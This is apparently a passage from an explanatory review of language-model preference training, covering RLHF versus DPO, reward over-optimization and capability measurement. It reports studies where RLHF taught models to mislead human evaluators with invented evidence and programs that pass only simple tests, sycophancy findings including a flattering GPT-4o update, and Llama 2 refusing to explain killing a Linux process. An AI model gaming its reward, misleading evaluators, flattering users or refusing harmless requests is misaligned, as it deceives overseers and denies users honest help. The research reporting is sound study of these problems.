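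These advantages are real but fairly small for such an expensive model. By comparison, preference training alone had given the largest InstructGPT a win rate of 73.4% over the SFT model of the same size. The difference was bigger on factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with definite answers, GPT-4.5 was right 62.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.2%. The selection hypothesis would predict this contrast, because by 2025 feedback had already made ordinary answers pleasant to read, and additional scale mostly added knowledge that many everyday questions do not need.

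The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI did not disclose the models' sizes and may have given them different feedback training. Pretraining was also not the best way to improve every ability. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a high school math competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but OpenAI's much smaller reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3% after large-scale reinforcement learning.

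### Text prediction as a measure of capability

In a November 2026 debate about how to slow down AI development, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers use their many other techniques mostly for "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he therefore proposed using perplexity to compare developers' progress and published OpenAI's own figures.

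Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They proposed that laboratories agree on limits on their models' capability and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They did not say where the first limit should be.

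*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that text-prediction loss on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The modest gains from GPT-4.5 may therefore be a poor guide to what better pretraining was contributing by late 2026.

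Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that the loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind Kaplan's objection. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

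| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, while o3 gained 22 points at almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, and would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning.

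These figures are strong evidence that pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability. They are weaker evidence against the selection hypothesis, because the index does not measure whether a model succeeds at least once in many attempts. A model can therefore gain points by solving reliably what its base model could already solve occasionally. Models such as o3 also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation per answer. Their reinforcement learning relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, so the 22 points do not show what human preference judgments alone can add.

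The loss can also err in the other direction and understate a model's ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives such text zero probability. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but a developer could hide a model's ability in subtler ways.

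If later training only selects from abilities the base model already has, its gains should eventually run out when the base model stops improving. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for this limit in open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models, or whether the gains would continue if developers could no longer improve pretraining. Larsen and colleagues are also unsure how much later training can achieve without better base models, but think existing ones may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

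## Why learning from a judge can beat learning from examples

Training one model with feedback and another by imitation on the same data would help show why imitation does worse. If imitation is the wrong objective, the model trained with feedback should still do better, but if poor demonstrations are the cause, most of the gap should close.

OpenAI's experiments could not answer this because they changed two things at once. The feedback models learned from preferences instead of demonstrations, and they also trained on fresh outputs of their own instead of a fixed set of texts. A developer can make either change without the other:

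| Human data | Training on fixed texts | Training on the model's fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning that rewards similarity to a demonstration |
| Preferences | DPO | RLHF, or DPO on new pairs that a reward model has ranked |

Experiments with equal budgets suggest that preference data adds something beyond demonstrations, but the two kinds of data contain different information. The bottom row allows a cleaner test because DPO and RLHF can learn from the same human judgments.

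### Why the reward model should not help

The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model is a processed version of the labelers' choices, so its scores for new summaries contain no information about people's preferences that was not already in those choices. RLHF should therefore do no better than a method that fits the policy to the choices directly.

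Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the two methods produce the same policy. The proof starts from the fact that a policy can serve as a reward model, if we use the logarithm of the probability it gives an output as that output's score. Direct training looks for the policy that makes the labelers' choices most probable:

maximize Σ log σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected))

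This is DPO without the starting model's probabilities. The two-stage method first fits a reward model r in the usual way, which amounts to maximizing the same expression with r in place of log π. It then looks for the policy with the highest sum of average reward and entropy, which measures how varied the outputs are. That policy is

π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Now suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the scores that some policy could supply. Its search is then the same as direct training's search, and it finds r = log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct training finds. Putting this into the last formula gives exp(log π̂) = π̂, with Z equal to 1 because the probabilities in π̂ already add up to one. The second stage has only recovered the policy that direct training would have found.

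For example, if labelers prefer summary A to summary B 73% of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward is 1. The two-stage policy then writes A about 2.7 times as often as B, and direct training produces the same ratio.

The proof assumes that both searches find the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. The second assumption is fairly realistic, since developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy. The proof requires no particular amount or variety of data. A second version includes the KL penalty and arrives at DPO if the model can represent the best policy.

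### The same judgments with different results

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on OpenAI's Reddit summarization data. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit users' summaries, then trained them further on about 93,000 of the labelers' comparisons. They used DPO with the same settings throughout to avoid comparing two different algorithms.

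The offline version applied DPO to the labelers' pairs. For the online version, the researchers trained a reward model on those pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained it on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The policy generated all the summaries in one batch, whereas ordinary RLHF keeps sampling new outputs as the policy changes.

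The online version clearly won, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers trained both versions on smaller shares of the data. Both versions took the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the lead. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with DPO more than a second pass over the labelers' pairs did.

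GPT-4o's preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation either. The extra online round also improved how well the policies met a training objective that combines fit to the human data with closeness to the starting model.

### Five explanations that fell short

The simplest explanation is that a model learns more from judgments of its own outputs than from judgments of other models' outputs. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model, not a person, labeled the fresh outputs, using what it had learned from the old pairs. In principle, one could even calculate the best policy for a given reward model without drawing any samples.

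Offline training might also let the policy drift further from its starting model. The researchers accept that this contributes. But in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap, and in their own experiments both versions had the same safeguard against drift.

Fresh samples may make the search easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. If so, adding more samples should help further. But when the researchers nearly tripled the training set by adding the posts they had used for supervised fine-tuning, the win rate hardly changed.

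Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. OpenAI's labelers had compared summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced those comparisons with pairs written by the SFT model and judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training after DPO still improved the policy, which counts against this explanation.

However, online training that started from the SFT model only matched DPO in this test. The fixed pairs here were the model's own outputs, so the tie suggests that part of the original gap came from training on other models' summaries. The first explanation may therefore matter more than the researchers suggest.

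Reward models might also generalize better than policies to unfamiliar outputs. Swamy and colleagues compared three judges built from the same network. An ordinary reward model, which gives each summary a single score, was the most accurate on comparisons it had not seen. A policy that scored summaries by summing its token log probabilities came second, and a policy trained with DPO came last. The judges ranked in the same order when used for best-of-N sampling with large N. Reward models therefore do generalize better, but they are already better on familiar kinds of summary, and the researchers still had to explain why.

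### One rule for judging and many for writing

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Computer scientists call this difference a generation–verification gap, and they know of many problems where checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

Suppose a post contains three facts. Fact A takes 14 words and is worth 8 points. Facts B and C take 12 words each and are worth 6 points each. A summary must state its facts in the order they appear in the post, and it scores zero if it is longer than 24 words.

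The judge needs one short rule, which is to add up the points if the summary is within the limit. The writer has to decide whether to begin with A, the most valuable fact. A leaves no room for another fact and earns only 8 points, while B and C together earn 12, so the writer should not begin with A. But if C took 10 words instead of 12, A and C would fit together and earn 14, and the writer should begin with A. Because the right first word depends on the length of the last fact, a writer who learned case by case would need a different rule for each combination of lengths, while the judge could use the same rule for all of them.

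A policy that doubles as a judge has to learn these harder rules, because it scores a summary one token at a time. Its score for each step has to take into account every way the summary could continue. For the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy, the value Q of a first step is

Q(first step) = log Σ exp(r(summary))

where the sum covers every summary that begins with that step. In the example, beginning with A has a value of about 8 and beginning with B about 12, so the policy begins with B about 55 times as often. When fact C loses two words, the value of beginning with A rises to 14, and the policy begins with A about 7 times as often as with B. DPO has to learn such values from the labelers' choices. A reward model only has to learn the points and the word limit, and reinforcement learning can work out what follows from them.

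The theorem can be correct even though the experiment came out differently. The two networks can represent the same functions, but neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. With limited data, the reward model can therefore find a simple rule, and the second stage then considers only policies that are best for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods would agree again if DPO could search only the smaller set, but nobody knows a practical way to restrict the search except by training a reward model first.

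On this account, fresh samples let the policy learn what a simple rule implies for each word it writes, but add no information about what people want. With unlimited human data, the advantage should disappear, because the data would show the right choice in every situation.

### How well this explanation holds up

If judging is simpler than writing, a small reward model should be good enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling worked nearly as well with a reward model much smaller than the policy as with one of the same size. A much larger reward model did not clearly help. OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model also learned from a reward model much smaller than itself.

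This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the largest Pythia model in the study was only about five times the size of the smallest. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured for reward models, a fivefold increase in size would add only about 4 percentage points of accuracy. Best-of-N sampling might not reveal a difference that small, especially at the low temperature the researchers used, which makes the candidate summaries more alike.

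The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage where judging is as hard as writing. The researchers created two such tasks:

- For two-word summaries, the policy has almost nothing to plan, so choosing the words is about as simple as judging them. Online training after DPO raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- For summaries scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, a perfect judge has to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. Online training did not help at all, although a second pass of DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

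Both predictions came true, but each result could have another cause. A two-word summary may leave little to improve, and a reward model that predicted ROUGE-L poorly would also have been of little use.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge this explanation more directly in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agree that a policy used as a reward model generalizes worse than a model with a separate scoring layer, especially on unfamiliar data. But they present evidence against the idea that it does worse because it has to both write and judge. They conclude that seemingly minor design choices can greatly affect how well reward models generalize. If they are right, judging may well be easier than writing, but that may not be why DPO falls behind.

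The experiment is strong evidence that the training method can matter even when the human judgments are the same, but the explanation is less certain. Swamy and colleagues tested only small models on versions of one summarization task, and GPT-4o judged most of the results.

### Reinforcement learning from demonstrations

Fresh outputs can also help when the human data are demonstrations. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, had a base model write eight answers to each prompt and rewarded those that were close in meaning to the demonstration. To measure this, a separate embedding model E turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning:

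reward = E(answer) · E(demonstration) / (|E(answer)| |E(demonstration)|)

The reward is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so an answer can get a high reward by making the same points in different words. The imitation loss depends on the exact words of the demonstration.

The researchers compared this method, RLSR, with supervised fine-tuning on two sets of 100,000 demonstrations, using three base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the smaller of two embedding models, RLSR beat supervised fine-tuning on 9 to 16 of 18 benchmarks, depending on the base model and the data. On AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed opponent's, RLSR raised the length-corrected win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 21.0% to 26.3%. Supervised fine-tuning followed by RLSR raised it to 30.7%.

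The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on one of the datasets show more clearly what each method changed. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests whether answers follow exact instructions.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.0% | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1% | 58.4% | 4.1% |
| RLSR | 32.7% | 20.6% | 8.6% |
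| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLSR | 24.3% | 62.7% | 10.8% |

RLSR kept nearly all of the base model's score on MMLU-Pro, where supervised fine-tuning lost ten points, but it taught the model very little about following exact instructions. An answer that breaks a format rule can be very close in meaning to a demonstration that follows it, so the two may earn almost the same reward. On the other dataset, supervised fine-tuning also gave Llama a better AlpacaEval score, 14.9% to RLSR's 11.2%.

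The same demonstrations can therefore produce quite different models, although this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The embedding model had learned from other text, so its scores contained information that was not available in supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also used learning rates 10 to 30 times lower for RLSR, which may be one reason RLSR changed the base model less.

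### Learning from rejected outputs

Preference data also show a model what to avoid. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred output in each pair ignores the rejected output, but DPO uses it. PPO similarly makes outputs with below-average rewards less likely.

The two outputs in a preference pair are often similar. Suppose two summaries share their first 20 words, and only the last few words of one are wrong. Supervised training on the good summary raises the probability of the shared opening, so it can make the bad summary more likely too. In the DPO loss, the shared opening cancels out, so training concentrates on the words that differ.

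In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed with real preference data that supervised training on the preferred outputs also raised the probability of the rejected ones. They then studied when it helps to lower the probability of bad outputs and when it helps to train on fresh samples.

In one test, the reward favored the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote. PPO learned faster when its samples came from a more recent version of the policy, and DPO did much better than supervised training on the preferred answers. In another test, the reward favored answers of about average length, which the starting model already wrote. Fresher samples made little difference, and DPO did no better than supervised training. When good outputs were rare, applying DPO to fresh samples worked best.

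In these results, both the imitation objective and the quality of the demonstrations may have contributed to the advantage of feedback training over model size. A model trained on worse demonstrations writes good outputs less often, so the choice of training method should matter more. OpenAI's Reddit summaries were therefore a favorable case for feedback training. With excellent demonstrations, supervised training might have done nearly as well.

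DPO on fixed pairs can lower the probability of the preferred outputs as well as the rejected ones, as it did when Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model must then give more probability to outputs outside the training data, which may be good or bad. Fresh samples can reveal such outputs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that training on current outputs can expose ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons hide. It adds that this mostly reshapes what the model already writes, which fits the view that feedback selects from existing abilities.

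### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

The training method may matter more when the test differs from the training data. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images as well as text. In a card game, it had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets. After some initial supervised fine-tuning, the researchers gave one copy more of the same training and another copy reinforcement learning, with equal computing power. They then changed the task:

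| Change in the test | Before | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Directions such as "left" replace compass directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Pictures of red cards replace black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Street images from cities around the world replace New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

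The second row gives the share of correct steps, and the others give the share of tasks completed. More supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in every case, most of all when the direction words changed. Reinforcement learning always helped, although the gain from 11.5% to 15.0% is small.

This experiment gave both methods the same computing power but different information. During reinforcement learning, a program told the model whether each attempt was right and let it try again, while the demonstrations contained no such feedback. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new card values by 6.0 percentage points with up to ten checks per problem, compared with 0.5 points with a single check.

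Reinforcement learning also depended on the supervised stage. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage in the card game, every run failed because the base model wrote rambling answers that the program could not score. After too much supervised training, reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rules.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning, but looks for the cause in the data and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to close the gap. It also notes that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers have sometimes reasoned better than models trained with reinforcement learning. The choice of examples could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of the training method.

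Swamy and colleagues expect fresh samples to matter even more for agents that have to plan over many steps, but *OffSeeker* (2026) argues that agents can do long research tasks without online reinforcement learning, which is expensive. A supervised model made several attempts at each task, and a powerful language model scored them. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave four pairs per task, and about 21,000 pairs remained for DPO after filtering.

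The two positions differ less than they seem to. In *OffSeeker*, DPO trained the same model that had produced the attempts, and in the Pythia experiments the online version also generated all its summaries in a single batch. But the judge in *OffSeeker* was a separate, powerful model, so its scores could add information that the original training data lacked.

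## How far preference training can go before quality falls

A reward model's scores improve a policy only as long as they track what people want. If the policy starts to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, further training raises the score but makes the outputs worse, so preference training has its own objective mismatch. Imitation has no close counterpart to this over-optimization. A model that imitates people more closely levels off near the human standard, whereas a policy trained on preferences can rise above that standard, then peak and decline.

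### Summaries past the peak

Stiennon and colleagues looked for the point where quality peaks by training policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different sizes. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the results beside the reward model's predictions.

As the researchers relaxed the penalty and the policies moved further from the supervised model, the reward model predicted that labelers would increasingly prefer the policies' summaries. The labelers' actual preference also rose at first, then lagged behind the prediction and fell. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that labelers considered worse.

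The researchers attributed the drop in quality to the reward model's limited size and the small, narrow set of summaries it had learned from. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Best-of-N sampling would need about 10^109 samples per post to move the outputs that far. Reinforcement learning can therefore reach outputs that no practical amount of sampling would find, and the reward model had not been trained on anything like them.

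The small feedback model's 61% win rate is reliable because labelers measured it directly. But the developers had to stop training at the right point, which can't be identified from the reward model's score.

### Formulas for the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human judgments would be very expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an output. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller reward model, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

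With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The gold score starts at zero. The coefficient α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how soon errors offset the gains. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α / (2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. At the reinforcement learning peak, the gold score is β · d.

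The researchers published the coefficients only as plots, so the values here are illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning gives:

| KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 144 | 0.07 |
| 196 | −0.78 |

At a KL divergence of about 150, the policy is no better than before training, and after that it is worse.

Larger reward models had a lower β, while α stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. Small changes in β have a large effect. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak from 1.79 to 2.24 and moves it from a KL divergence of 20 to 41.

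More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas training on four times as many different comparisons did.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

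Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle at an earlier point. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

DPO has no separate reward model, but its output quality also falls when training goes too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

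### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

Random errors in the reward model explain why real gains are smaller than predicted ones. Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then, measured from the average,

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If true quality and scoring error vary equally, outputs that score 2 points above the mean are, on average, only 1 point better in quality. Choosing higher-scoring outputs still improves quality, so this kind of error cannot make quality fall as training continues.

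For quality to fall, the reward model must become less reliable as the outputs change. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher, even when they are far longer than anyone wants. The OpenAI researchers think errors of this kind cause most of the decline.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten samples, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

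The gold model is itself only a reward model. The experiment measures how far smaller models depart from it, but not the further gap between the labels and what people want.

### More accurate judges that trained worse writers

A reward model can agree with more of the labels and still be worse to train on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language-model judges that write their verdicts as text. Some answered with a single letter, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers used these judges to train story-writing policies with DPO on fresh pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, rated the results.

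On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the single-letter judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with single-letter judges reached a higher peak. Policies trained with reasoning judges then lost an average of 130 Elo points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with single-letter judges. In a separate test, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

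The size of the judge mattered about as much as the size of the policy. With single-letter judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 when its judge was the same size and at 1,719 when its judge had 14 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked only slightly higher, at 1,736. A developer could therefore get almost the same improvement by enlarging the judge, which users never run, instead of the policy.

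These rankings depend heavily on the gold judge. It comes from the same model family as the other judges and also gives single-letter verdicts, so it may share the preferences of the single-letter judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the single-letter side in 42, close to an even split. No humans judged the stories, and Raychev and colleagues do not claim that people would agree with the rankings.

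### Three links that can fail

Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe the mismatch more broadly in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Developers fit a reward model, train a policy on its scores and evaluate the finished model. Each stage has its own measure of success, and the three measures don't necessarily improve together.

The over-optimization curves show that policy training can keep raising the reward model's score after outputs stop improving. The reward model can also fail to match the evaluation. Developers usually choose a reward model for its agreement with held-out human choices, which tends to reach only 60% to 75%, and the people who made those choices may want different things from the eventual users. Policy training can also make a model do worse on some evaluations, as when RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on reading tests even though labelers liked its answers more.

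One of Lambert and Calandra's examples is the chat version of Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Training had evidently rewarded refusals of violent-sounding requests too much. DPO reduces the mismatch between the reward model and the policy by combining them, but the choice of preference data and evaluation remains a problem.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper without new experiments, but its account fits the evidence better than the view that preference training removes the mismatch between what a model is trained to do and what users want. Preference training replaces the goal of imitating what people write with the goal of scoring well on a model's estimate of what judges choose. The new goal is often closer to what users want, but it becomes less reliable the harder one trains on it.

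### Wrong answers that people approve

Even a model that predicted the judges' ratings perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for being right.

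For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
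|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

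The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests even when they failed many of the official ones. On the reading task, the model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence.

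When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model got better at the task and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The study's main limitations are its small models and short time limits. Judging a summary of a short Reddit post is much easier than checking a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the results raise more doubt about preference training on hard tasks than about OpenAI's summarization study.

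### Agreement with the user

Judges may also reward sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned an answer and asked if the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

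The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a regression to the human choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

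Training on human preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced others. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so imitation training had probably contributed too.

A reward model can fail to select truthful responses even when the language model produces them. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 responses to each. On the hardest misconceptions, the response that Claude 2's reward model picked was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect reward model would have reduced this to about 25%, because for most of the misconceptions at least one response was truthful.

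Newer evidence suggests that people's taste for agreement is weaker than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less:

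| Preference data | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Arena voters, however, favored agreement most when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly preferred responses that corrected such users. The exact figures depend on how a language model classified the claims and responses.

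A reward model could still exaggerate a weak preference for agreement, as some did with length.

OpenAI faced this problem in a product used by millions of people. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

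The update did well on standard tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' ratings over the testers' impressions. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is a judgment made within days rather than the result of a controlled experiment. Still, the case shows that a developer can regret releasing a model that users preferred in a short trial.

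### Less variety

Preference training can also make outputs more alike, even if the judges make no mistakes. Suppose two openings for a story are almost equally good, with rewards that differ by 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges prefer the better one 57% of the time. If the starting model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward writes the better one 95% of the time, since e^(0.3/0.1) is about 20.

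A taste for familiar text would narrow the outputs further. Suppose judges add a small bonus, ε log π₀(y | x), for text that the starting model finds probable. If q is the rest of the reward, the best policy becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + ε/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β)

With ε and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2, so two equally good openings with starting probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%. The same sharpening helped base models solve math problems, which have only one right answer, but in stories it removes variety that readers may value.

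One policy that Raychev and colleagues trained gave 94% of its stories at the peak the same opening line, and the gold judge still rated it highly. A win rate cannot reveal this repetition, because judges see one story from the policy at a time. Lambert and Calandra also list reduced diversity as a known problem of RLHF, citing a 2023 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues.

A loss of variety matters little to someone who wants a single summary, but a lot to someone who asks for twenty ideas. Some of InstructGPT's customers asked for ideas, but the main comparisons with GPT-3 did not measure variety.

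### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to collect new judgments of the policy's current outputs and refit the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the possible benefit from its curve. If training covers the same distance d in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score rises by

β · d · log k

In the earlier example, two rounds instead of one would raise the score at the old peak from 1.79 to about 3.03. The researchers did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and cannot hold for very many short rounds. Anthropic's weekly updates, which crowdworkers clearly preferred, are consistent with it.

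New judgments are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to make better use of old ones in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They periodically retrained the reward model, giving more weight to pairs of outputs that the current policy was more likely to generate. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as scored by a larger reward model.

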